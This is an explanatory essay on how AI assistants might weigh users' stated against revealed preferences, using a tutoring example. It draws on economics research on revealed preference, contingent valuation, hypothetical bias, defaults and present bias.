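# When a user's stated and revealed preferences disagree: which should an AI assistant follow?

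## What stated and revealed preferences are

A stated preference is what a person says they want, for example in a survey, on a settings page, in an instruction or in conversation. A revealed preference is what an observer infers that the person wants, based on their choices and actions. Economists have worked with both for most of a century. The two often disagree, which has become a practical problem for AI assistants. An assistant that adapts to its user can draw on both what the user says and what the user does, but it still has to reply when they conflict.

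Suppose a student tells an assistant on Sunday, "make me work problems out, don't give me answers", then asks for the answer on eight of the next ten evenings. If the assistant follows Sunday's instruction, it will offer hints on those eight evenings and withhold the solution. If it learns from the pattern of requests, it will soon give solutions by default. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use almost the same case, a learner who keeps requesting direct answers, in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a long survey from Stanford University. They leave open which preference should take priority, and what a system should do with patterns that users "exhibit but might not endorse upon reflection".

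### Two ways to learn what people want

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 because he was dissatisfied with how economists talked about utility. They held that people act to maximize their utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody could define well or measure. When asked what utility was, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless the act satisfied them most. Samuelson (1970) said in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, that this amounted to "people do what they do". He wanted a version of the theory that observed prices and purchases could refute.

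Suppose coffee costs $2 a cup and tea $1, and a shopper buys three coffees and one tea for $7. One coffee and three teas would have cost only $5, so the shopper reveals a preference for the basket they bought. A week later the prices have swapped, and the shopper buys one coffee and three teas for $7, although the old basket now costs $5. No single ranking of baskets can explain both purchases. In general, let p₁ and q₁ be the prices and quantities on the first occasion and p₂ and q₂ those on the second, so that p₁·q₂ is the cost of the second basket at the first prices. If someone consistently maximizes their preferences, p₁·q₂ < p₁·q₁ and p₂·q₁ < p₂·q₂ will never both hold. This is one form of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. With more than two goods, longer cycles can also occur (A over B, B over C, C over A). Samuelson could not prove that ruling out these cycles was enough to guarantee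 that a single ranking could explain the purchases. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950.

The axiom tests only whether choices are consistent. A shopper can pass it while buying things that do them no good. Inferring preferences from choices also requires knowing what else the person could have chosen. This is easy to work out from a price list, but harder for a student at a keyboard, who could have asked for a hint, kept struggling or gone to bed.

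Many goods, such as a beautiful landscape or a less silted stream, are not bought by the unit, so there are no purchases to study. In *Contingent Valuation* (2005), Carson and Hanemann trace the idea of asking the public directly to the economists Bowen in 1943 and Ciriacy-Wantrup in 1947. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed it for soil conservation but, according to the economist Paul Portney, never tried it. Davis did, in a 1963 Harvard dissertation on recreation in the Maine woods, using an interviewer who acted as a seller and tried to draw out each visitor's highest bid. The method is now called contingent valuation because the value it yields depends on the imaginary market described in the survey. It usually aims to measure willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something.

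Samuelson distrusted the approach because, as he pointed out in a 1954 paper on public goods, each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals": someone who feigns indifference to a park may enjoy it while others pay. Davis later compared his own survey estimate with one based on what visitors spent on travel, and the two were close. One such result could not settle the matter, and economists spent decades measuring hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay.

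Carson and Hanemann regard the two approaches as complementary. Behavior is real, but inferring the value of clean air from a trip or a house purchase takes a good deal of modeling, and a new policy may change the conditions under which people made those choices. Researchers can use a survey to ask people about something that has never existed. Carson (2012), in a later essay also titled *Contingent Valuation*, compares two estimates of the harm from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. One, based on lost recreation days in Prince William Sound, came to $4 million. The other, from a survey that Carson worked on for the state of Alaska, put the American public's willingness to pay to avoid a similar spill at about $3 billion. Most people who cared about that coast were never going to visit it, so their behavior didn't reflect their concern. Similarly, if the assistant has never offered the student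 a half-finished solution to complete, nobody can tell from the logs whether the student would have liked one.

### The signals an assistant receives

Four sorts of evidence reach an assistant, and they divide less neatly than the economists' two terms suggest.

A standing instruction is a stated preference that a user writes in advance to govern later conversations. Sunday's message is one, and so is anything a user types into a settings page under a heading such as "how should I respond?". Some are concrete, like the student's, and others name broad virtues such as accuracy or creativity. This difference seems to matter a lot. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people scored the importance of attributes such as factuality and helpfulness and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People's relative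 priorities among seven such attributes did not predict how much a response's length affected their ratings. But those who had asked for shorter answers in written comments, even on earlier conversations, did give length less weight. The comparison is a little uneven, since length was not among the seven attributes. Still, a settings page that had users choose between broad virtues would have missed a preference they could express once they had a response in front of them.

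The current request is what the user asks for now: the answer to question four, please.

Users can rate a response after seeing it, with a thumbs-up or a score. Ziems and colleagues list ratings among behavioral signals, but users intend a rating, unlike a click, as a judgment of the response. They usually make that judgment before they have acted on the response. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser tool that asks people to judge a model's output immediately and again later, after they have had a chance to use it. In a two-week trial, the later judgments of accuracy, trust and relevance differed from the immediate ones. The trial had eight participants, which is enough to show that people revise their ratings but too few to show much about how often. Our student might well rate a clean solution highly on Tuesday night and think less of it during the exam.

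Behavioral signals are anything else the user does that a system records, such as returning, making an edit, rephrasing a question or having a long conversation. Users supply them without effort, and they are correspondingly hard to interpret. A long conversation may mean that the user is absorbed in the problem or that the assistant has repeatedly misunderstood it.

The current request is both a stated and a revealed preference. When the student types "just give me the answer", they are stating a want and also choosing to get the solution at once over a hint or another ten minutes of work. An analyst who treats the message as a statement will conclude that the student has said two incompatible things, while one who treats it as behavior will conclude that the student says one thing and does another.

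Carson argues that a yes-or-no answer to a well-built survey is economic behavior, much like a vote on a ballot proposition, when respondents believe a government may act on their answers and could make them pay accordingly. By that reasoning, Sunday's instruction was also something of a choice, since the student had every reason to expect the assistant to obey it. The two messages differ mainly in timing and scope. On Sunday the student set a rule for many evenings at a moment when following it required no effort, while on Tuesday the student decided about one problem with the effort of solving it directly ahead. Describing the case as words against deeds hides these differences, which are what an assistant most needs to know about.

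### Five reasons for disagreement

Some apparent disagreements between stated and revealed preferences come from poor measurement. Chen and colleagues found that people who prioritized an attribute favored models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but did not favor responses that scored higher on the researchers' text measures of that attribute. Similarly, an assistant that equates "concise" with a low word count could wrongly conclude that a user's choices contradict their stated preference for concise answers.

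Where the disagreement is real, it can arise in at least five ways.

| Cause | How it might have happened to the student |
|---|---|
| The user cannot put the preference into words | The student wanted to see the method explained, and "don't give me answers" was the nearest phrase to hand. |
| The user describes an ideal | The student wrote what a serious student would write. |
| The user lapses | The student still wants to learn but is tired at eleven at night, asks for the answer and regrets it in the morning. |
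| The user has changed their mind | After a few evenings the student decided that studying full solutions works better. |
| The user faces a different situation | The instruction was about new material, and the evening requests are to check finished work. |

If an instruction is poorly worded, the user's behavior should correct it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveler who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover, which the traveler would have ruled out if they had thought of it. In their experiment, people chose between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. The agent predicted a person's later choices better when the model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the instructions from that person's earlier choices than when the person wrote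 them. A more informative description was therefore possible, but people had trouble writing it. An assistant might similarly look at which replies the student found useful and propose a better-worded rule.

An assistant needs more tact when a stated preference expresses an ideal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) studies whether language models' own choices match their stated principles. It draws on economic research to observe that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while people make choices under constraints and trade-offs. If Sunday's message was that sort of answer, strict enforcement would hold the student to a standard they never meant to live by. But people can also hold an ideal sincerely and want help reaching it. It would help to know how much effort the student would accept to reach theirs, which the student left out of the original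 instruction.

If the eight requests are lapses, the advice reverses. Solving a problem takes effort tonight, while the benefit comes at the exam, and people tend to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, which economists call present bias. The student wrote the instruction to prevent such requests, so an assistant that learned from them would gradually weaken that safeguard. The instruction has the stronger claim here, or at least the assistant should remind the student of it before giving the solution.

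A change of mind produces the same log but calls for the opposite treatment, because the instruction is out of date and the recent requests should replace it. Ziems and colleagues observe that current personalization methods mostly treat preferences as static, and they list distinguishing passing preferences from lasting ones among the unsolved problems. The student has changed their mind if they would not write the same instruction again on the next calm Sunday, which has not come yet.

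If the student's two messages differ only because the situation does, the assistant doesn't have to overrule either one. It can follow the instruction for new material and give answers freely when the student is checking work. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, a laboratory study of human choice, raises a more radical possibility. It notes that preferences shift with context, framing and the number of options, so people may construct them at the moment of choosing. If so, it would be a mistake to look for one real preference behind the student's two messages.

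Eight requests in ten evenings fit any of the five explanations, or a mixture, such as fatigue on three evenings and checking on five. If the assistant mistakes a lapse for a change of mind, the student learns less, while if it makes the opposite mistake, it will nag them about a rule they have dropped. The assistant can ask, but the reply will be another stated preference, and the student may again struggle for words or describe an ideal.

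### Welfare as a third thing

Ellis and Huang scored each agent by how often it predicted a participant's later choices. This is a fair measure when the disagreement comes from how people word their preferences. But with the tired student, an assistant would get a perfect score by predicting every lapse and supplying the answer in advance. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when present bias or a wish to look good makes statements and choices differ, the person's true preferences may be unclear.

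The underlying issue is welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper on the idea of "true preference", describes the consensus among economists before behavioral economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s: people's preferences were complete, consistent and independent of irrelevant features of the situation, and choices revealed them. On those assumptions, preferences could serve as the measure of welfare. Experiments then showed that real choices violate the assumptions in systematic ways, and that some of the influences on choice have no plausible bearing on anyone's good. For example, if the student asks for solutions more often when the button for them is at the top of the screen, the button's position has changed the student's choice but not the student's interests.

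Statements cannot simply take over the role, because the student may be sincere on Sunday and wrong about how people learn mathematics. Philosophers and economists sometimes turn to idealized preferences. *Preferences*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, defines these as the preferences a person would hold with perfect information and judgment. No assistant can observe them, and according to the same section, preferences may fail to capture other important things, such as autonomy. The student's stakes plausibly include how much mathematics they know by the end of term, how much sleep they get, and whether they remain the one who decides how to study. A full worked solution followed at once by a fresh problem of the same kind might serve them better than hints or bare answers, although the student has never asked for that and the assistant has never offered it.

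## How far survey answers depart from what people pay

Economists can measure hypothetical bias unusually well because both what people say they would pay and what they actually pay are in dollars. Their findings are relevant to how much an assistant should discount what its user claims to want.

### How a survey puts a price on a coastline

Contingent valuation surveys often present the imaginary market as a vote. Carson describes how a careful survey works. The interviewer explains a problem, such as the risk of another large oil spill, in language that someone without a high school degree can follow. The interviewer then describes a plan the government is considering and how every household would have to pay for it, usually through a tax or a higher utility bill. Next, the interviewer asks the valuation question, for example whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost their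 household $30. The researchers vary that price at random between respondents. Afterwards the interviewer checks whether people believed what they heard, since someone who expected the plan to fail was answering a different question. The Exxon Valdez survey was 39 pages long, not counting the maps, photographs and display cards.

Respondents in such a survey don't name the most they would pay, so the analyst infers it from how support falls as the price rises. Suppose 80% vote yes at $10, 50% at $30 and 20% at $100. Then about 30% would pay at least $10 but less than $30, another 30% at least $30 but less than $100, and 20% $100 or more. Counting everyone at the bottom of their range gives an average willingness to pay of 0.3 × $10 + 0.3 × $30 + 0.2 × $100, or $32 per household. This estimate is deliberately low, because some people in the top group might have paid $500. Even so, it comes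 to $3.2 billion across the roughly 100 million households in the United States at the time.

In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, that damages for harm to nature could include losses to people who never visit the place, provided those losses could be measured reliably. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 then required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing the damage from spills. Alaska had meanwhile shown its survey results to Exxon, and the case settled for about $3 billion. Exxon later held a conference on research it had sponsored while preparing for the case, and the overall conclusion was that contingent valuation was unreliable. NOAA needed to know for its rules whether survey answers were accurate enough to count as evidence, so it asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

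Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, agreed with critics that people tend to overstate what they would pay. They still thought a good survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment", but they set demanding conditions. Interviewers should preferably meet respondents in person, pose the question as a vote on a stated price, and remind people of the other things they could buy and of similar places that remain undamaged. Where the design left room for judgment, researchers should choose the option that produced the lower figure. The panel did not endorse correcting the answers by dividing them by a standard number. "No automatic or mechanical calibration of responses seems to be possible," they wrote, and they left judges and juries to argue over each case. Researchers have since assembled two large sets of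 comparisons between stated and revealed values. On average, the stated values are higher than the revealed ones in one set and lower in the other.

### Comparisons with real payments

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled studies in which researchers asked the same question hypothetically and with real money. They found 59 studies that reported both amounts and kept 28, which supplied 83 comparisons. They dropped comparisons that used different formats for the hypothetical and real answers, such as an open question for one and an auction for the other, because the formats alone could produce a difference.

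The ratio of hypothetical to actual value across the comparisons ranged from 0.76 to 25.08, with a mean of 2.60. The median was 1.35, so in half of the comparisons the hypothetical value was at most 35% above the actual one. A few very large ratios pull the mean up, so the common belief that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two or three fits the mean but exaggerates the typical result.

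The bias grew with the amount stated. In the simplest equation that Murphy and colleagues fitted, with H for the hypothetical value and A for the actual one,

ln A = 0.199 + 0.498 ln H + 0.046 (ln H)².

Murphy and colleagues predict a payment of $3.89 from a stated $7.18, a ratio of 1.84, and a payment of $10.24 from a stated $26.55, a ratio of 2.59. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the ratio at about 1 for a stated $10, 1.5 for $21.50 and 2 for $32.50. The ratio rises with the stated amount in both sets of figures, but its level differs so much between them that a reader could not use them together to correct a particular answer. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to which variables they include, and that there is no theory of hypothetical bias to determine which ones belong.

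One of their more consistent findings is that people overstate what they would pay by less when they choose between options than when they come up with a figure themselves. The options may remind them of alternatives, and some formats let them express doubt. The bias was also larger among students, but nearly all the students took part in group settings such as classrooms and computer labs, so the setting could equally explain the difference.

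A field experiment that the NOAA panel discusses suggests why survey answers can exceed actual payments. Duffield and Patterson asked one group whether they would hypothetically contribute to keeping water flowing in two Montana rivers, and gave a parallel group the chance to contribute immediately. More people said they would give than gave, but among those who said yes, the hypothetical and actual sums were similar. The respondents knew roughly how much they would give if they contributed, but were wrong, or overoptimistic, about whether they would contribute.

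Later work has covered more studies but has not settled how large the gap is. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, reviewed more than 500 articles and analyzed 131 studies. They also found less bias in experiments where people choose among several described options. Auctions offered little improvement over an ordinary referendum question, although many researchers had expected them to bring answers closer to what people would actually pay.

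A large recent experiment found no significant overstatement. In *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ*, Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025) studied over 2,100 investors in France and Germany. Each had €500 to invest and chose six times among four real bond funds, which differed in sustainability, past returns, fees and the share of European issuers. Half of the investors made hypothetical choices. The others knew that the researchers would draw ten people, carry out one choice for each and pay out the value of the fund a year later. Those choosing hypothetically were not willing to pay significantly more for sustainability, and in some subsamples they were willing to pay less, although one might expect people to exaggerate how much they value it.

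The second group had real money at stake, but not much. The February 2025 version of the paper explains that the ten winners were drawn from 3,545 people because the wider project included other groups. Fees on the funds ranged from 0.44% to 6.67%, so choosing the most expensive fund over the cheapest would cost a winner about €31. Given the odds of winning, the expected cost was about nine cents. Paying randomly chosen participants is standard in the field, and people may well think a small chance of €500 is worth some thought. But two groups can also give similar answers because neither has much at stake. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) raises a broader objection to recent null results. Experimenters often care most about how an intervention changes people's choices, and showing that average choices are similar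 with and without real stakes does not establish that the intervention's effect is similar too.

### Comparisons with estimates from behavior

A second group of studies compares survey answers with values inferred from what people do, as Davis did in Maine. For example, an analyst can treat anglers' travel costs as the price of visiting a river, then estimate what a visit is worth from how the number of visits falls with distance.

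Carson, Flores and colleagues (1996), in *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies*, found 83 studies with 616 comparisons between survey estimates and estimates based on behavior. The survey estimate averaged 0.89 times the behavior-based one (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.96), and the median ratio was 0.75. When they gave each study equal weight, the mean ratio rose to 0.92 and the interval included 1. The survey estimate was lower in nearly 70% of the comparisons, so on this evidence surveys give slightly lower values, if anything.

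Murphy and colleagues describe the 0.89 as a "strong correlation" between hypothetical and market behavior, but it is a ratio. The rank correlation in the same data is 0.78. The correlation measures how well surveys rank what people value, while the ratio measures how close the stated amounts are to the real ones. If every respondent stated three times their true value, the correlation would be perfect but the ratio would be 3. An assistant needs only the right ranking to decide which of two styles a user prefers, but it needs the right level to decide how much extra effort the user will accept.

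Survey answers can be a third higher than cash payments yet a tenth lower than estimates from behavior because the two comparisons test different things. When someone pays for the good they were asked about, the payment can serve as the true answer, and any difference counts as survey error. Researchers call this a test of criterion validity. An estimate from travel costs is itself uncertain, because the analyst has to decide what an hour of driving is worth and which other rivers the angler might have visited. A survey that disagrees with the estimate may be the more accurate of the two. Agreement between two imperfect methods, called convergent validity, is reassuring, but disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

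The 1995 draft of Carson and colleagues' paper shows how much the analyst's decisions can matter. One study in their collection deliberately varied its assumptions to demonstrate this, and it supplied four of the ten largest ratios of survey estimates to behavior-based estimates and seven of the ten smallest. In another study, two survey estimates were five times as high as one behavior-based estimate for the same good and half as high as another.

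The two collections also cover different goods. Carson and colleagues left out private goods, and 432 of their 616 comparisons concern recreation, mostly outdoors, often with people interviewed at the site. An angler at a familiar river may be better able to judge what the day is worth than a student in a laboratory is to value an unfamiliar product. That could explain some of the difference, although neither analysis was designed to test it.

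### What a stated $20 is worth

If a person says they would pay $20 for something, an analyst can use any of these ratios to estimate what they would really pay.

| Basis of the correction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real payments, median ratio (Murphy and colleagues) | $20 ÷ 1.35 | about $15 |
| Real payments, mean ratio (Murphy and colleagues) | $20 ÷ 2.60 | about $8 |
| Behavior-based estimates, mean ratio (Carson and colleagues) | $20 ÷ 0.89 | about $22 |
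| Behavior-based estimates, mean of the inverted ratios (Carson and colleagues) | $20 × 5.67 | about $113 |

The last two rows use the same 616 comparisons. Carson and colleagues calculated the ratio both ways and found that behavior-based estimates averaged 5.67 times the survey estimates, far above the 1.12 you would get by inverting the mean of 0.89. The gap arises because inverting each ratio before averaging does not generally invert the mean. Suppose a survey gives double the behavior-based value for one good and half of it for another. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25, so surveys appear to run 25% too high. Inverted, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, with the same mean, so surveys appear to run too low. Medians avoid this problem. Using either the median ratio of 0.75 or its inverted counterpart of 1.34, the $20 survey answer corresponds to a behavior-based value of about $27.

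So the panel was right to refuse a standard correction. Even sensible corrections turn a stated $20 into amounts from $8 to $27, and the best one depends on what the person was valuing, how the interviewer asked and how large the sum was. Analysts who have both survey answers and actual payments for the same people can estimate the correction instead of borrowing one.

### Carson and Hausman in 2012

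In the fall of 2012 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published sharply opposed assessments of such surveys by Carson and the economist Jerry Hausman. Both had been involved in the debate before. Carson disclosed that he had led the economic part of the government's damage assessment for the Exxon Valdez, and Hausman had edited the papers from Exxon's conference.

Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, named three problems that he thought two decades of research had failed to fix. People overstate what they would pay, demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and give answers that barely change with the amount of the good on offer. He considered the last problem the hardest to solve. He concluded that respondents often have no stable preference to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Until researchers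 resolved these problems, he wanted contingent valuation to have "zero weight in public decision-making", with experts and the political process deciding instead.

In the most famous example of the third problem, shoppers said they would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. Carson points out that the shoppers were also told that the smaller number was "much less than 1%" of the population and the larger "about 2%", which many ecologists might treat as equivalent. When his coauthor Hanemann repeated the survey in a shopping mall with 1% and 10% of the birds at risk, people offered substantially more to save the larger number. Carson had earlier found 30 studies in which separate groups valued a smaller and a larger version of a good and gave significantly different answers. In two large surveys, about pollution off Los Angeles and conservation at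 Kakadu in Australia, people valued the larger version nearly twice as much.

Carson answers Hausman's other complaints by arguing that markets have the same defects. The gap between buying and selling prices is about as large with real goods as in surveys, and students' valuations of coffee and pizza also fail to add up. On overstatement, Carson doubts the relevance of laboratory studies in which experimenters repeatedly tell people that nothing depends on their answers, since a good survey tells them the opposite. He prefers to compare surveys with votes on nearly identical ballot measures, which the survey results match closely.

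Carson has the stronger argument on whether answers ever respond to scale, but showing that people will pay more for more doesn't show that they will pay the right amount more. "Zero weight" is also hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.78, because even a badly biased measure can be informative if the bias is fairly regular. But that correlation comes from goods that people use, such as rivers and beaches, and the fiercest argument was about places most respondents would never see. Nobody can check answers about those places against behavior, so Hausman's suspicion that people make them up is still hard to refute.

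Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, answered Hausman point by point but did not claim the matter was settled in the method's favor. Researchers have continued to use the method. *Contemporary guidance for stated preference studies* (2017) updated and broadened the NOAA guidelines, and Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) report in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* that the single yes-or-no vote is still commonly used.

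### Why people overstate

The simplest explanation is that survey respondents don't have to give up anything to name an amount. The NOAA panel imagined someone who says they would pay $100 to reduce the risk of an oil spill. That person might well lower the figure if asked which planned purchases they would give up. The same problem arises when people are asked about many causes separately. A household that considers each cause alone might honestly offer $50 to prevent one spill, $50 for polluted groundwater, $50 for a hazy view, and so on through a list whose total could exceed its income.

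People also like to appear and feel generous, and an interviewer who asks about saving a coastline seems to want a yes. Critics of the method suspect that many answers express approval of the cause, or the "warm glow" of supporting it, and would be the same for a project half the size. Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues (2010), in *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, state the criticism more generally, saying that answers reflect how people would like to behave.

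Finally, people can benefit from overstating what they would pay. If a charity asks whether you would contribute to a new park, and you want the park, your best answer is yes, because the charity may then launch its appeal and you can leave the contributing to others. Carson thinks it is puzzling that the gap between such pledges and actual gifts isn't larger. Similarly, saying you would buy a new product makes a firm more likely to offer it, without committing you to buy it.

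Strategy can also push answers down, as Samuelson feared. People asked about a product already on sale tend to say they would buy less of it than they do, perhaps hoping for a lower price. When asked an open question such as "how much at most would you pay?", respondents have reason to exaggerate if they think the total will decide whether a project goes ahead, and to understate if they think their own figure will set their tax. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, therefore define hypothetical bias without specifying a direction.

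### Making answers more honest

The most fundamental remedy is consequentiality, the respondent's belief that the answer may affect what happens. Suppose a plan would cost your household $30 and is worth v dollars to you. If p is the probability that your vote tips the decision, voting yes instead of no is worth p × (v − $30) to you on average. For any p above zero, this is positive when v is above $30 and negative when v is below $30, so the honest vote is the best one. If p is zero, every answer is equally good for you, and you can say whatever is pleasant.

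The result depends on conditions that Carson worked out with Theodore Groves. Everyone must be required to pay if the plan passes, which rules out the trick with the charity. The offer must also be final, so that nobody refuses in the hope of a better one. Penn and Hu found that stressing consequences significantly reduced hypothetical bias, and Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, a trade-press report on their work, puts the reduction at 95%. But researchers can only tell respondents that their answers count. Some will not believe it, and those who already like the plan may be more likely to believe it. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, also cite work suggesting that people who think they are imposing a tax on everyone may vote out of responsibility to others and set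 their own preference aside.

A cheap talk script is easier to add. Before the question, the interviewer explains that people often say they would pay more than they do and asks the respondent to avoid this. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that such scripts lower stated values by about 20% on average. The scripts work better alongside reminders about budgets and substitutes. They also work better where the bias is larger, so some studies that found no effect may have had little bias to remove. The effect can wear off quickly. Howard, Roe and Nisbet (2019), in *Hypothetical Bias Mitigation in Choice Experiments*, asked Ohio residents to choose among policies to reduce harmful algae in Lake Erie. Respondents who had read the script paid more attention to price in the choices immediately after it, but not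 in later ones.

Another approach is to ask respondents, after they answer, how sure they are. The analyst might then count a yes as a no unless the certainty rating is above some cutoff. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, reports that such adjustments can bring stated values down to actual cash contributions. But they require the right cutoff, and there is no obvious way to find it without real payments for comparison.

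Choice-matching is meant to reward honest answers about something that may never exist. Zawojska and Krawczyk asked residents of Warsaw how much extra tax they would pay each year for five years to install solar panels that would supply electricity to stations and parks. The procedure adds a second question, about how much the respondent would pay for a different product that is on sale. When the purchase takes place, the organizers may replace the respondent's figure for the product with the figure given by someone whose answer about the panels was similar. If people who value the panels alike also value the product alike, each respondent does best by answering truthfully about the panels, because a false answer could match them with someone of different tastes, whose figure would then determine their purchase.

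In Warsaw, choice-matching raised the stated amounts, whereas it would be expected to lower them if hypothetical bias were exaggeration. Zawojska and Krawczyk argue that the result may still favor the method. Their account of open questions suggests a possible reason, which is that respondents understate their figure when they fear it will set their own tax. Since nobody paid for the panels, the experiment cannot show which group's answers were closer to the truth.

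All these corrections assume that there is a bias to remove. In *Are we doing more harm than good?*, Chopra and Vossler (2024) tested three techniques both in a hypothetical setting and in one where there may be no such bias, because people really paid and had every reason to answer truthfully. Asking people to swear an oath lowered willingness to pay in the hypothetical setting, as intended, but raised it by more than 30% in the real one. Cheap talk left the real-payment average unchanged but created a stark difference between men and women. Adjusting for certainty cut the estimates substantially in both settings, though the real-payment answers had needed no correction. Since most survey respondents do seem to believe that their answers have consequences, an adjustment applied to everyone may distort more answers than it corrects. Chopra and Vossler recommend first asking who regards the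 survey as hypothetical and correcting only those people's answers.

### What carries over to an assistant

The dollar ratios do not carry over to the student's case. They describe people who were asked about a payment and, in most of the experiments, made it once, soon afterwards. The student has to make an effort night after night, and may give in to tiredness even after writing an honest instruction. The reasons survey answers go wrong are more useful, since one can check which of them apply.

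Several of these reasons do not apply to a specific instruction. The student expects the assistant to act on it, so p in the voting calculation is close to 1. The student also cannot free-ride, because no other household will do the algebra. Haghani and colleagues arrange evidence about choices on a five-step scale of realism, from surveys without consequences up to records of people who do not know they are being observed. An instruction that takes effect with the next message clearly belongs above the lowest step, which is where an onboarding questionnaire that changes nothing would go.

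But the instruction doesn't bind the student. The student can cancel it at any time by typing "just give me the answer", so it is more like a pledge to a charity than a vote on a tax, which people must pay if it passes. A student who is determined to struggle through problem sets and one who merely likes the idea will both find the instruction easy to write. To tell them apart, the assistant could ask, when it receives the instruction, what it should do if the student later asks for the solution anyway. This would remind the student of the effort involved, much as the panel wanted interviewers to remind people of their budgets.

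A vague settings page has most of the faults of a bad survey. If it asks whether the user values accuracy, brevity, rigor and being challenged, the user can say yes to all of them, like the household that offers $50 for every environmental problem in turn. This may partly explain why the broad priorities that Chen and colleagues studied were such poor predictors of how people rated actual responses. A better page would state the tradeoff and require a choice, for instance between hints that add about ten minutes to each problem and an immediate solution. It could also show two replies to the same question and ask which the user prefers. The NOAA panel noted that market researchers' surveys predict relative demand better than absolute demand, and an assistant often needs to know only which option the user prefers.

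A designer might add a line to the page warning that people often ask for more of a challenge than they turn out to want. Howard and colleagues' result suggests that the warning could help with a setting the user chooses right after reading it but would do little for choices several screens later. Chopra and Vossler's finding is a reason not to go further and have the assistant quietly discount whatever users say about themselves. Some users wrote their instructions knowing the downsides, and discounting what they said would introduce an error. An assistant could instead ask users whether they expect a setting to change its replies, and treat the stated preferences of those who don't as tentative.

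## How behavior can misstate what a user wants

Many ordinary conditions make users' behavior a poor guide to what they want. A designer who doubts what users say about themselves can look at what they do, since few people click on something to impress an interviewer, but how much the designer can infer from a choice depends on the conditions under which the user made it.

### Why people choose things they don't value

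*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. There is reason to think the two differ when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, but not when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. Four companies changed how new employees joined their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after starting work. When the company enrolled everyone who did not object, 86% to 96% were. Anyone inferring preferences from the enrollment records would have concluded that most employees did not want to join under the first system and that nearly all did under the second. Between 50 and 67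 of every 100 employees apparently went along with whichever system they found. Some may have meant to switch but kept putting it off because one more day's delay makes little difference, and others may have taken the default as advice.

An assistant that gives full solutions unless the user turns on a tutoring mode will produce equally misleading logs, because most users will leave the setting alone almost regardless of what they want. Turning the mode on is therefore stronger evidence of a user's preference than leaving it off.

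Limited attention has similar effects. Participation in savings plans is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra investment funds they offer. Two firms let employees who had not joined enroll by accepting a single preselected plan, while keeping all the other choices available. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, although the value of saving had not changed.

A choice can also rest on a false belief. Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which workers, on average, rated their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who buys the stock for safety wants safety but is mistaken about where to find it, and an observer who sees only the purchase can't tell the wish from the mistake. A student may ask for full solutions because they believe that reading a proof teaches as much as writing one. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* describes the general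 problem that people mispredict how an option will affect their welfare.

Sometimes the option a person wants does not exist. Someone who follows a colleague on social media for her research also gets her political opinions, because the follow button covers everything she posts. Following her doesn't show that the user wanted the politics. Habit can also mislead, because people may keep making a choice after the reason for it has gone. A user who typed "just the answer" throughout an easy course may keep typing it in a hard one.

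Present bias is harder to deal with because the person need not be ignorant, distracted or short of options. Beshears and colleagues give an example that fits the student well. A task costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units one period later. The person counts anything immediate in full and multiplies anything later by β, which is one half here. On Sunday, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so the task is worth

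−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1,

and the student plans to do it. On Tuesday night the effort is immediate:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1.

The student now declines, and will do so every night, without having learned anything new or changed their mind about the exam. Both valuations are sincere, and deciding which one counts as the mistake requires a judgment about welfare that we can't get from the choices alone.

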